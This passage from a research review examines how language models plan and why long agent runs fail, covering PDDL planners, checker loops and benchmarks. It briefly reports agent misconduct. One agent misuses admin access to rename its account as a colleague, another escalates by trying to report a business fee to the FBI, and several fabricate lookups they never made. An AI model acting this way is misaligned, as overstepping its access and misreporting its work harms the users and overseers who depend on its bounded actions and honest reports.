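| One route, no choices | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails more on longer routes |
| Many doors, with a rule that always gives the right one | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails more on longer routes |
| Many doors and no rule | Fails, and seldom turns back | Fails, and turns back to the wrong room or repeats dead ends | Fails, often by using doors that aren't there |
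| Many doors and no rule, but a program names the current room after each move | Still fails | Still fails | Improves greatly |

In the last version, the model would need to keep its notes and the full record of its moves. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the flaw in the one-move 8-puzzle test. A model may have all three weaknesses, in which case the differences between versions would show how much each one reduces its performance.

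In *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), a model moves through a hidden network and sees only the exits from its current point. A permitted move may lead to a dead end several steps later, and the model must then name which earlier point to return to. The researchers grade each return separately from the final result, so they can distinguish a model that never turns back from one that turns back to the wrong place.

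They used the task to train a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training that included failed paths, each labelled with the right point to return to, raised its success rate by 72.7 percentage points compared with training on successful paths alone. Models may therefore search poorly partly because they are trained on finished solutions, which leave out the wrong turns. On blocks tasks, the same change added only 13 points. The gain may be smaller there because a good procedure makes turning back mostly unnecessary, although the two tasks differ in other ways too.

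## What tools and outside checkers add to planning

When a model searches poorly, developers can have an ordinary program do the searching or the checking. Researchers have combined models with such programs in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and check | Guesses whole plans | Accepts a plan or reports its faults |
| Translate and solve | Writes the task in PDDL | Searches for a plan |
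| Guide the search | Writes code, once per domain, that estimates the distance to the goal | Searches, using that estimate |
| Act in a simulator | Chooses one action at a time | Applies the action and returns the new state |

### Guessing until a plan passes

Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that models can neither plan alone nor reliably check their own plans, call their arrangement LLM-Modulo. It runs as a loop:

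1. The model reads the task and guesses a plan.
2. The model rewrites the plan in the format each checker needs, such as a timeline.
3. The checkers test it. "Hard" checkers test correctness, for example whether every step is possible and the budget holds. "Soft" ones judge style and preferences, and may themselves be language models.
4. If every hard checker accepts the plan, the system can return it.
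5. Otherwise a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, and the model guesses again.

People help write the rules once per domain and clarify the goal once per task. They take no part in the loop itself, which avoids the Clever Hans problem.

Any plan that comes out is valid by the checkers' rules, because an invalid one cannot get past step 4. This would be true even if the model guessed at random. Whether a plan comes out at all depends on the guesses. If each guess has an independent chance p of being valid, the chance that at least one of k guesses passes is

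1 − (1 − p)^k

If each guess independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of 15 guesses is correct is 79% when p is 10%, 14% when p is 1%, and zero when p is zero. Useful feedback can raise p from one round to the next, but repeated guessing and checking still cannot establish that a task has no solution.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop in 2023 with GPT-4 and VAL. They used 50 tasks that GPT-4 had already failed in each of three domains and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

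| Domain | Solved at first attempt | Failed tasks solved with feedback | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, plain names | 34.3% | 41 of 50 | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 | 3.3 |
| Blocks, deceptive names | 4.3% | 5 of 50 | 7.0 |

Kambhampati and colleagues later quoted these results as overall success rates of 82%, 70% and 10%. Those figures understate the method's success, because the 50 tasks excluded any that GPT-4 had solved unaided. If the sampled tasks were typical of GPT-4's failures, the overall rates would be about 88%, 74% and 14%. Tasks with deceptive names remained hard because GPT-4 seldom produced a plan that VAL could accept.

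Travel planning shows the same limit. On an early benchmark, the best prompting methods gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a success rate of 0.7%. Kambhampati and colleagues turned requirements such as the budget into checkers, and ten rounds of feedback raised the rate about sixfold, but well over 90% of trips still had no acceptable plan. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains with several models in four scheduling domains, and the system is again guaranteed never to return a plan its checkers would reject.

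People are less dependable checkers. Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4's suggested plans to 48 people who were solving blocks tasks. These people did no better than 49 others who received no suggestions, and three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion.

### Translating the task for a planner

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) leaves all the planning to the planner Fast Downward. A human expert first writes the PDDL domain file. The language model then receives a task in plain English, with one example task and its PDDL version, and writes the task file. Fast Downward finds a plan from the two files, and the model translates that plan back into English.

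The researchers tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, with an example to follow, it produced valid plans for 24 of the 140 tasks. With the planner, the total was 97, and for 64 of those tasks the planner also found a provably shortest or lowest-cost plan within the 200-second limit. In a demonstration of why cost matters, a household robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can that lay on the way. Under GPT-4's own plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and went back for the can, at a cost of 31. The planner's route had a cost of 22.

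Most of the failures came from faulty translation. GPT-4 solved no Floortile tasks this way because its files left out facts such as which tiles were next to each other. Without the worked example, it solved no tasks in any domain. In one blocks task, its file didn't state that the bottom block was on the table and used a made-up name for the empty hand.

An omission that makes a task unsolvable is easy to detect. An error is worse if it leaves a solvable task that differs from the one the user meant, because the planner's guarantee covers only the files it receives. GPT-5-mini made this kind of error when it miscounted the squares in Sokoban corridors.

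*PDDLCoder*, a system from August 2026, removes the need for a human-written domain file. An agent reads an informal description that names the actions but not their preconditions or effects, then writes both the domain file and the problem file. It can edit the files, check their syntax, run the planner and use a second model call to review the resulting plan against the original description. It chooses which of these to do next, for up to 50 turns. A separate simulation, hidden from the agent, then tests whether the plan works.

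The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 106 tasks. "Wrong plans" are those that failed in the hidden simulation.

| Version | Solved | Wrong plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan directly | 79 | 27 |
| Model writes PDDL, with file-editing tools only | 68 | 19 |
| Syntax reports and planner added | 73 | 28 |
| Plan reviewer also added (full system) | 95 | 9 |
| Full set of tools, used in a fixed order | 60 | 25 |

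Translation alone was therefore worse than direct planning. The reviewer brought the largest improvement, even though it was a language model that could be wrong. In one domain, where a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, the agent often left out the rule that a ring underneath another cannot move, so the planner found plans that broke it. The reviewer could spot the problem from the ordinary meaning of the description, and the success rate rose from 40% to 93%.

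As with GPT-4 on plain blocks, criticism from a language model helped here, but the benefit varied. In Tower of Hanoi, the agent solved fewer tasks with the reviewer (15 of 20) than without it (17 of 20). A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, often missed the faults in its plans and finished with 31 incorrect plans.

The full system's overall lead of 16 tasks over direct planning also came mostly from one domain. It solved 14 more tasks in Satellite and three more in Hanoi, tied in Elevator, and solved one fewer with the rings. It used about 21 times as many tokens per task. Each version ran only once on each task, so small differences may be due to chance. The extra tokens could be worthwhile on large tasks, since direct planning failed on every task with more than 100 objects and the full system solved the largest one.

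Researchers disagree about how much of the work to give the planner. Saraiva and Kirste describe a growing view that models should make formal planners easier to use, not replace them. Kambhampati and colleagues call translating problems into a planner's notation a severely limited role for a model. They point out that a planner can handle only what its notation can express, whereas a loop of checkers can include any requirement that someone can test. They concede that a planner may use orders of magnitude less computing on problems it can solve.

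The planner can also direct the models. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, a classical planner decides which bookings a trip needs and in what order, and a language-model agent chooses each flight or hotel. Another component checks every booking and triggers a new plan if, for example, the times clash. Daneshi and colleagues advise against giving agents long tasks to organise by themselves.

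### Writing a guide for the search

Planners often struggle because their general-purpose estimates of distance to the goal are poor in a particular domain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models to write better ones. Such an estimate is called a heuristic, and their method produces one for a whole domain:

1. The model receives the domain file, a small and a large example task, two heuristics written for other domains, and some of the planner's code.
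2. It writes a heuristic as a Python function. The researchers repeat the same request 25 times.
3. A program tries all 25 on 99 training tasks and keeps the one that solves the most.
4. The planner uses that heuristic on every new task in the domain, with no further help from the model.

The planner always explores the state with the lowest heuristic estimate next. It considers only actions that the rules allow and stops only at a goal, so every plan it returns is valid, even if a bad heuristic slows the search.

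The heuristic that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for blocks adds 1 for each block out of place and 2 for every block on top of it. Suppose the planner has taken C off A in the three-block problem. If it puts A on B, the estimate is at least 3, because B is still out of place and has A on top. If it puts B on C instead, only A is out of place and the estimate is 1. The heuristic steers the search away from putting A on B first, the tempting move that causes the Sussman anomaly.

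A planner using R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 new tasks from eight domains. The same planner solved 243 with FF, a standard heuristic that ignores whatever actions make false, and 120 with no guidance. The planner was a slow teaching program written in Python, but with R1's heuristics it also solved more tasks than the much faster Fast Downward, which solved 324 with its best general heuristic. Many of the new tasks were far larger than the training ones, with up to 488 blocks compared with 29. R1's heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain.

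The gains were largest in Blocksworld (from 24 tasks to 66), Spanner (30 to 70) and Transport (29 to 59). R1's function for Spanner covers what FF overlooks by reserving a different spanner for each nut and adding a large penalty if there are too few spanners. However, the total fell from 31 to 30 in Sokoban and from 10 to 4 in Floortile. Evidently the models could write down useful knowledge about some domains but little about others.

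The study also compares R1 with V3, the DeepSeek model that R1 was built on. V3's heuristics solved 283 tasks, 90 fewer than R1's. Reasoning training therefore seems to help a model write heuristics for a planner, although most of the difference came from Blocksworld and Spanner, and V3 did better in Childsnack.

Corrêa and colleagues drew on *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), which uses heuristics written by a language model for tasks that involve quantities, including some that are hard to write in PDDL. The model's code often matched leading planners for such tasks.

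A model can also guide a search by suggesting a rough plan. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans for the blocks problems, both right and wrong, to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 from an empty draft, though its final plans were somewhat longer. When the problems used deceptive names, GPT-4's drafts saved no steps.

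### One action at a time in a simulator

The fourth arrangement lets the model explore for itself. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, could operate through tool calls. The model could list the possible actions, take one, see the resulting state, review its past actions, and return to the start if it seemed to be making no progress.

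The researchers compared this with having the same model write out whole plans. Each method had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| One action at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | – |

With the simulator, the model solved three more tasks but used 5.7 times as many tokens. With one run per task, a gap that small could easily be chance. Working step by step, the model found a valid 186-action plan for a task that Fast Downward failed to solve, but it solved only 20% of the tasks ranked 80th to 90th in difficulty, compared with 50% when it wrote whole plans.

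The whole-plan method also had help from a program that checked each plan. If a plan was invalid, the model started afresh without being told why. On the tasks it failed, the model typically made 15 attempts. The experiment therefore compared step-by-step simulation with repeated guessing aided by an external checker. It doesn't show how much a simulator would add to a single unaided attempt, where the gain might well be larger.

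### Why a failing test helps more than a legal move

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of information the simulator returns. Suppose that, in the three-block problem, the model unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. The simulator reports that each action succeeded and that the goal is still unmet, as it was at the start. These replies don't show that the last two actions were a mistake and that A will have to come off again. The model has the full state and the goal, but it must judge its own progress.

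It sometimes judged badly. On six tasks it declared the problem unsolvable and stopped early, although the whole-plan method solved four of them.

A failing software test gives more direction than a report on whether a move is legal. If an online shop charges 88 for an order that should cost 57, a test can show both numbers and identify the function that produced the wrong one, so the programmer or the model knows roughly where to look. A legal-move report rules out only one kind of mistake, which the simulator's list of possible actions had already made easy to avoid.

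Studies that varied the feedback mostly support this account, though the size of the effect differs. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 planning tasks when VAL reported only whether a plan was valid, and 43 when it listed either the first error or every error. The researchers concluded that detail made little difference, but a gap of six tasks is too small to settle whether it did.

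Stechly and colleagues likewise credited much of the improvement in their later experiments to having enough guesses and a reliable checker. But on plain blocks in that study, naming the first error raised GPT-4's score from 60% to 87%, a gain that is hard to attribute to extra guesses. Outside planning, *MathConstruct* (2025) tested models on problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 66.9% of them when a checker described its specific mistakes, compared with 60.5% when it was told only about format errors.

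These results may partly explain why coding agents have done so well. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that programming never had a ready-made solver, so the field has relied on proposing code and checking it. Coding agents work much like LLM-Modulo, with compilers and tests as the checkers. Göbel and colleagues attribute the large gains of coding agents to this objective feedback rather than to better reasoning.

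That is plausible, but their experiment included no programming tasks and only one small model. Coding agents may also benefit from the huge amount of code in their training data. The researchers propose a more direct test, in which each of the simulator's replies would include an estimate of the remaining distance. A sharp rise in success would show that the missing signal was the problem.

Tests also check less than VAL, which compares a plan against the complete formal definition of the task. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so a coding agent can pass all of them and still deliver a faulty program.

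### Whether planning with a tool counts as planning

If a model writes a planner, runs it and returns the result, researchers disagree about whether the model has planned.

Kambhampati's group would not credit a model with planning when an external planner finds the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues write that translating tasks for a planner provides no evidence about a model's internal planning abilities. Kambhampati and colleagues add that people enthusiastic about agents often confuse acting with planning, since being able to call a tool doesn't ensure that a series of calls will reach a goal. On this view, Fast Downward did the planning in LLM+P, and GPT-4 translated for it.

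Liu and colleagues, by contrast, describe LLM+P as adding planning capabilities to existing models. They see no more reason to train a model to plan unaided than to train it to do long arithmetic when it could use a calculator. Corrêa and colleagues similarly present model-written heuristics as a way to improve the planning capabilities of language models, even though a conventional program carries out the search.

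Both descriptions are accurate, but one applies to the model and the other to the whole system. How much credit the model deserves depends on what it contributed. In LLM+P, people supplied both the rules and the search method. In PDDLCoder, the model also had to work out the rules. The agents that wrote their own schedulers for space missions chose the method as well, so they seem to have done at least some of the planning. But standard search algorithms are common in training data, so writing one may take more programming knowledge than foresight.

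Someone who only needs a valid delivery schedule has little reason to care who gets the credit for it. It matters more whether the formal description matches the real job. Nine of PDDLCoder's plans satisfied the rules the model had written but still failed in the simulation, and no improvement to the planner would have prevented those failures.

The distinction matters in practice when the tool doesn't fit the work. A model that schedules deliveries perfectly with a planning tool may be no help in organising a wedding, where much of what matters is hard to write down as rules. For that kind of job, a score achieved with the tool is a poor guide, so the buyer needs to know how well the model plans without it.

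## Where long agent runs go wrong

Better planning can prevent only the failures that bad planning causes, so its value depends on how common those failures are. You can't tell from a final score whether the plan or its execution was at fault, so several studies from 2026 examined where and why long runs fail.

### Whole projects and their parts

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later parts of each project depended on earlier decisions, calculations and files, and a project could take thousands of steps. No agent finished a whole project, and the strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a fuller one.

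If a project had only five subtasks and each succeeded independently 38.5% of the time, an agent would finish fewer than 1% of projects, so the zero is less surprising than it sounds. A more informative result is that agents did substantially better when they attempted some of the same subtasks separately, under the same scoring criteria. Inside a project, they failed at work they could otherwise do. An earlier stage may have passed on a wrong value, past mistakes in the record may have made new ones more likely, or the agents may have lost track of what remained to be done. The comparison doesn't separate these causes.

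Small faults can also keep a long project from fully working without any failure of planning. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) had agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The 544 test plans averaged 32 per product. A model that passed each one independently 98% of the time would pass all 32 in about 52% of builds, so scattered faults are enough to explain the gap. The gap is also closing, since one model family's share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53% over three releases.

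Another possible cause is that agents misunderstand the goal. In *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026), six combinations of model and scaffold took over existing software projects and had to work out the current requirements from a long history of requests. On average they fully delivered 4.95% of the changes, and 8.11% when given the correct requirements. Misunderstood requirements therefore don't seem to have been the main obstacle, though the two figures may come from different sets of tasks. With the requirements supplied, 96% of the programs still built and 91% passed the tests of their existing functions, but only 9% passed the tests of the requested change. These tests can't show whether the agents chose the wrong changes or coded the right ones badly.

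### A full memory and a late delivery

Long runs also fill an agent's memory. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) examined whether this explains breakdowns, using a simulated vending-machine business. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered stock by email, set prices, and sent a helper to fill the machine. Each step was easy, but a typical run used about 25 million tokens. The agent could save notes, but it saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record.

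Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Sales did not consistently stop around when the memory filled, as they should have if full memory caused such breakdowns. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a link, but Haiku's early failures must have had another cause.

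The usual cause was a mistaken belief that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and the agent assumed on that morning that the goods were already there, although they could arrive later in the day. It sent the helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Sonnet instead decided the business had failed, declared it closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

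The current version of the test covers a full simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page (mid-2026), even the top models earned only a small fraction of the $63,000 that Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates a strong human strategy could make. As *AutoVend* (2026) points out, such final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Explaining them requires examining the runs.

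### Two thousand failed runs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a large-scale test of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks lengthened in controlled stages. For the web and operating-system tasks, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had always solved, then inserted necessary steps or joined several tasks together. Success fell sharply in all four domains. On simulated robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate dropped from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest.

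Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. A language model judge sorted the failures into seven categories: planning errors, disturbances in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and memory limits. The table gives the share that the judge attributed to planning.

| Runs | Failed runs | Planning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 582 | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% |
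| Database | 53 | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, all domains | 1,145 | 64.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, all domains | 850 | 46.5% |

The average share, weighted by the number of failed runs, is 51% across the four domains and 57% across the two models. These averages should be equal, so the overall share is uncertain by several points. It also depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because operating-system tasks account for almost two thirds of the failures.

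The robot figure is largely a result of the design. The model received the objects' positions and a list of four possible actions, then wrote a complete plan for the simulator to carry out, so few kinds of error other than planning errors were possible. In one sample run, the plan has an arm grasp a cube, then move to a second cube and grasp again without releasing the first. This is the same mistake as picking up B in blocks world while the hand still holds C.

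Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix failures on long tasks. Two models from 2025 are weak evidence for that forecast, and the rapid rise in Catasta's test is evidence against it.

### What the judge counted as planning

The study's definition of planning errors covers both sub-plan errors and action errors. In a sub-plan error, the agent divides the goal into wrong, missing or badly ordered steps. In an action error, it chooses or issues a wrong action despite a suitable plan. Action errors include syntax errors and wrong command options, most of which Sinha and colleagues would call execution errors. Wang, Bai and colleagues write that sub-plan errors were especially common, but the shares in the table combine both kinds.

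The definition therefore inflates the planning share, while the sorting rule may reduce it. For their sample runs, the researchers first asked whether the environment had made the action ineffective, then whether the action broke an explicit instruction, then whether the agent had invented something. They considered planning only after that, along with forgetting, accumulated errors and memory. If a bad plan led an agent to break an instruction, they would record the failure as a misread instruction.

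The researchers tested the labels on 40 failed runs, about 2% of the total, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two human experts reached 0.61, and the judge and one human annotator reached 0.84. If chance alone would produce agreement on 30% of runs, the two experts agreed on about 73% and the judge and the annotator on about 89%.

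On that assumption, the experts disagreed about more than a quarter of the runs. The judge may have matched one person's reading of the categories, perhaps because the researchers had calibrated it against human labels, so its higher figure doesn't show that its labels were more accurate than the experts'.

### Blocking the tools an agent needs

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by using tasks with known solutions. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Each tool turns some kinds of information into others, such as a product name and a store name into that store's stock status. The agent starts with a few facts and searches for tools by describing the information it has or wants. It needs at least five different tool calls to reach the answer. Because every valid route is known, a program can check whether a call made progress.

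In planning terms, the state is the set of kinds of information obtained so far, D. A successful call to a tool τ adds the tool's outputs to it:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ D_out(τ)

Nothing leaves the set, so subgoals can't undo one another as they do in the Sussman anomaly, and a useless call wastes only a turn. The hard part is finding the right tools without seeing the full list, then choosing among those found.

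Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of tasks, the most of the ten models, and GPT-5.4 solved 51.9%. GPT-5.4 Mini solved 3.1%, but more than half of its tool calls were invalid, for example because their arguments didn't match what the tool required. These tool-use errors would have made even a good plan fail.

In the replanning test, the researchers replaced some of the tools on the valid routes but always left at least one route intact. A replacement might return an error message, silently return a wrong value (such as a refund status of "tuna"), or perform a similar function instead of the original one. When only one valid route was left, GPT-5.4's score fell to around 30%. When that route was the longest, the score was 11.4%.

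An agent in this test has to detect that a route is closed and find another, which is planning. But the longest route also requires more correct calls, and accuracy generally fell with length even when nothing was blocked. Comparing this route with unblocked tasks of the same length would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from replanning. Wrong values returned without warning hurt every model tested this way more than error messages or misleading tools did. The agent may never have detected that these values called for a new plan.

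Giving agents more chances helped only a little. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, and most models gained less than five percentage points.

In 72.4% of its failed runs without blocking, GPT-5.4 made some progress, then made a useless call and never progressed again. Liu, Lin and colleagues call this "irrecoverable drift", but information is never lost in these tasks, so an agent with turns left could always have recovered. GPT-5.4 used an average of 23 of the 100 turns allowed.

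In failed runs, the agent had already found a helpful tool before 78% of its useless calls, so finding tools wasn't usually the obstacle. Agents mostly called tools they had found recently, and the useful one was often further back in the record, which suggests a problem with memory or attention. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool turned up again after the agent had drifted, and agents still often failed to choose it. They probably also judge poorly which step leads towards the goal.

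### Where errors enter

A useless call may result from a fault much earlier in the run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and recorded where the fault entered, how it spread and whether any agent noticed. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) likewise found that most failures on 20 long programming tasks occurred early.

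The share of faults that count as planning failures depends on which of the study's classifications is used. By stage, 24 of the 95 faults (25%) arose while an agent was choosing a plan or next action or dividing up the work, and 34 arose while it was carrying out an operation. By kind, 40 (42%) were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and another 25 were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup the agent never made. The figures differ because an agent can make a wrong decision at any stage, including during execution.

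In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Systems responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan. The plans might have been reasonable if the belief had been true, though to an observer they look like repeated bad planning.

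These figures need some caution because a reader who knows that a run failed can spot contradictory evidence more easily. The study also includes no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore contradictions and still succeed.

The researchers have no figure for agreement between human labellers on their categories. They compared 88 of Claude's starting points with existing human labels for the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two were within one step in 59% of runs. Claude's was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier starting point isn't necessarily a disagreement, because a decisive mistake can follow from an older one.

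Other labels give the wrong cause. In 26 of 58 runs from one public collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of those 25 failures. Labels for symptoms are no better a guide to causes. The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 of the 95 runs, and the faults behind it ranged from wrong decisions and fabrications to garbled handovers between agents.

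### One run under several definitions

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

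The researchers attribute the failure to the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The table compares that judgement with the results of applying other definitions to the same events.

| Definition | What decides the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Error-entry study, by stage | The agent chose to rename an account | Planning |
| Mirage study, applied to the renaming | The action didn't serve the goal | Planning error |
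| Mirage study, applied to the message | The action had the wrong target | Misread instruction |
| Mirage study, applied to the waiting | The agent believed it had asked Alex | False assumption |
| PlanBench-XL | No step produced information needed for the goal | No progress at any point |
| Human "decisive step" | Writing to the right person might have saved the run | Probably execution |
| Sinha and colleagues' view | The task already supplied the plan: ask, copy, start | Execution |

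Each label is defensible, but they suggest different repairs. An agent that plans badly might need to compare ways of finding a colleague before it acts. One that sends messages to the wrong person needs to check the recipient, and one that waits forever needs a time limit.

Rerunning the agent from just before the message, with the account still renamed and only the recipient corrected, could settle part of the question. If the agent then finished the task, the renaming was strange and unauthorised but didn't cause the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't done reruns to test which safeguards would have worked.

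### Which failures can be assigned

One way to identify a planning failure is to ask whether the run would still have failed if the agent had understood the situation correctly and carried out every step it chose perfectly. If so, the plan was at fault. The robot that grasps a second cube with a full hand clearly has its steps in the wrong order. So does the agent in one of Wang, Bai and colleagues' database examples, which deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data and cannot recover when the copy fails. An agent also fails at planning if it gives up after an explicit error even though it has already found a tool that opens another route.

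Some failures plainly have nothing to do with the agent's plan, such as a crash caused by a content filter or a typo in an otherwise correct command. The same is true of fabricated results when the agent correctly decided to look something up but then didn't do it.

For many of the remaining failures, the record alone doesn't show whether planning was the cause. The vending agent that restocked too early had a sensible plan but wrongly believed its delivery had arrived. It planned badly after the error, but might never have done so without that false belief. Much the same is true of an agent misled by a wrong value that raised no error. When an agent departs from its stated plan, a reader can't always tell whether it forgot the plan or decided to change it. An agent in a plain loop may never state a plan, so there is nothing to compare its actions with.

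So none of these studies measures the share of failures caused by planning errors in the narrow sense. The Mirage study's 51–57% includes slips in single actions, and the error-entry study's 25% counts only faults that entered at one stage. Planning errors are common by either count, but neither study shows that they cause most failures in realistic work.

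## Whether an explicit planning step improves agents

Researchers can test an explicit planning step by keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffold. This is more direct than examining records of failed runs, which aren't enough to determine how much planning matters.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ran the same models under three conditions:

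- **Plain loop.** The model chooses one action at a time and writes no plan beforehand.
- **Plan in the prompt.** The model first writes a plan, and the same loop receives it as text.
- **Enforced plan.** The model names one of four kinds of planning, and a program built for that kind controls the run.

The four kinds of planning differ in how much can change during the task. A predefined plan stays fixed. With a sequential plan, the model can revise the remaining steps after each result. With a hierarchical plan, a coordinating model splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. In search, the model writes up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a judge model pick the most promising run without knowing which ones succeeded.

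The tests were 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, and web tasks from WebArena (204) and Mind2Web (1,341). The table gives average success rates over three runs. The last column shows which kind of plan did best when the researchers imposed it on every task.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain loop | Plan in the prompt | Model's chosen kind, enforced | Best single kind, enforced |
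|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
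| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2% | 33.8% | 40.4% | 57.7% (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 31.8% | 30.4% | 43.2% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 5.2% (search) |
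| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 5.1% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.7% (predefined) |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. The success rate rose in six of the twelve rows and fell in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. In the plain loop, DeepSeek solved three times as many SWE-bench tasks as Gemma.

### Plans that agents don't keep

One possible reason is that the agents often didn't follow their plans. Oota and colleagues wrote a program that compared each plan in the prompt with the actions that followed. It counted a plan as kept only if the agent carried out every step in order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The agents kept 22–27% of their plans on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web and 12–25% on SWE-bench. The researchers summarise these three benchmarks as 22–45%, but Gemma kept only 12% on SWE-bench. On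 WebArena, the agents kept 42–68%.

These percentages understate how often the agents followed individual steps, because a single missing step counts against the whole plan. DeepSeek fully followed 27.4% of its ALFWorld plans, which averaged 6.2 steps. An agent that followed each step 81% of the time would have about the same result. It would also fully follow about 35% of five-step plans and 23% of seven-step plans, close to DeepSeek's 36.7% for plans of four or five steps and 21.4% for six or seven.

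Some departures may also have been sensible, such as when an agent finds a tomato on the counter and skips the planned trip to the fridge. People find such cases hard to judge. Two annotators who read 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and the program's labels matched each annotator's about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

### Where the gains from enforcement come from

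Enforcing plans had a much larger effect. In the study's headline results, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. However, the 92% and 44% results use whichever kind of plan worked best for DeepSeek on each benchmark, which the researchers could identify only after running all four kinds. When DeepSeek chose the kind itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench.

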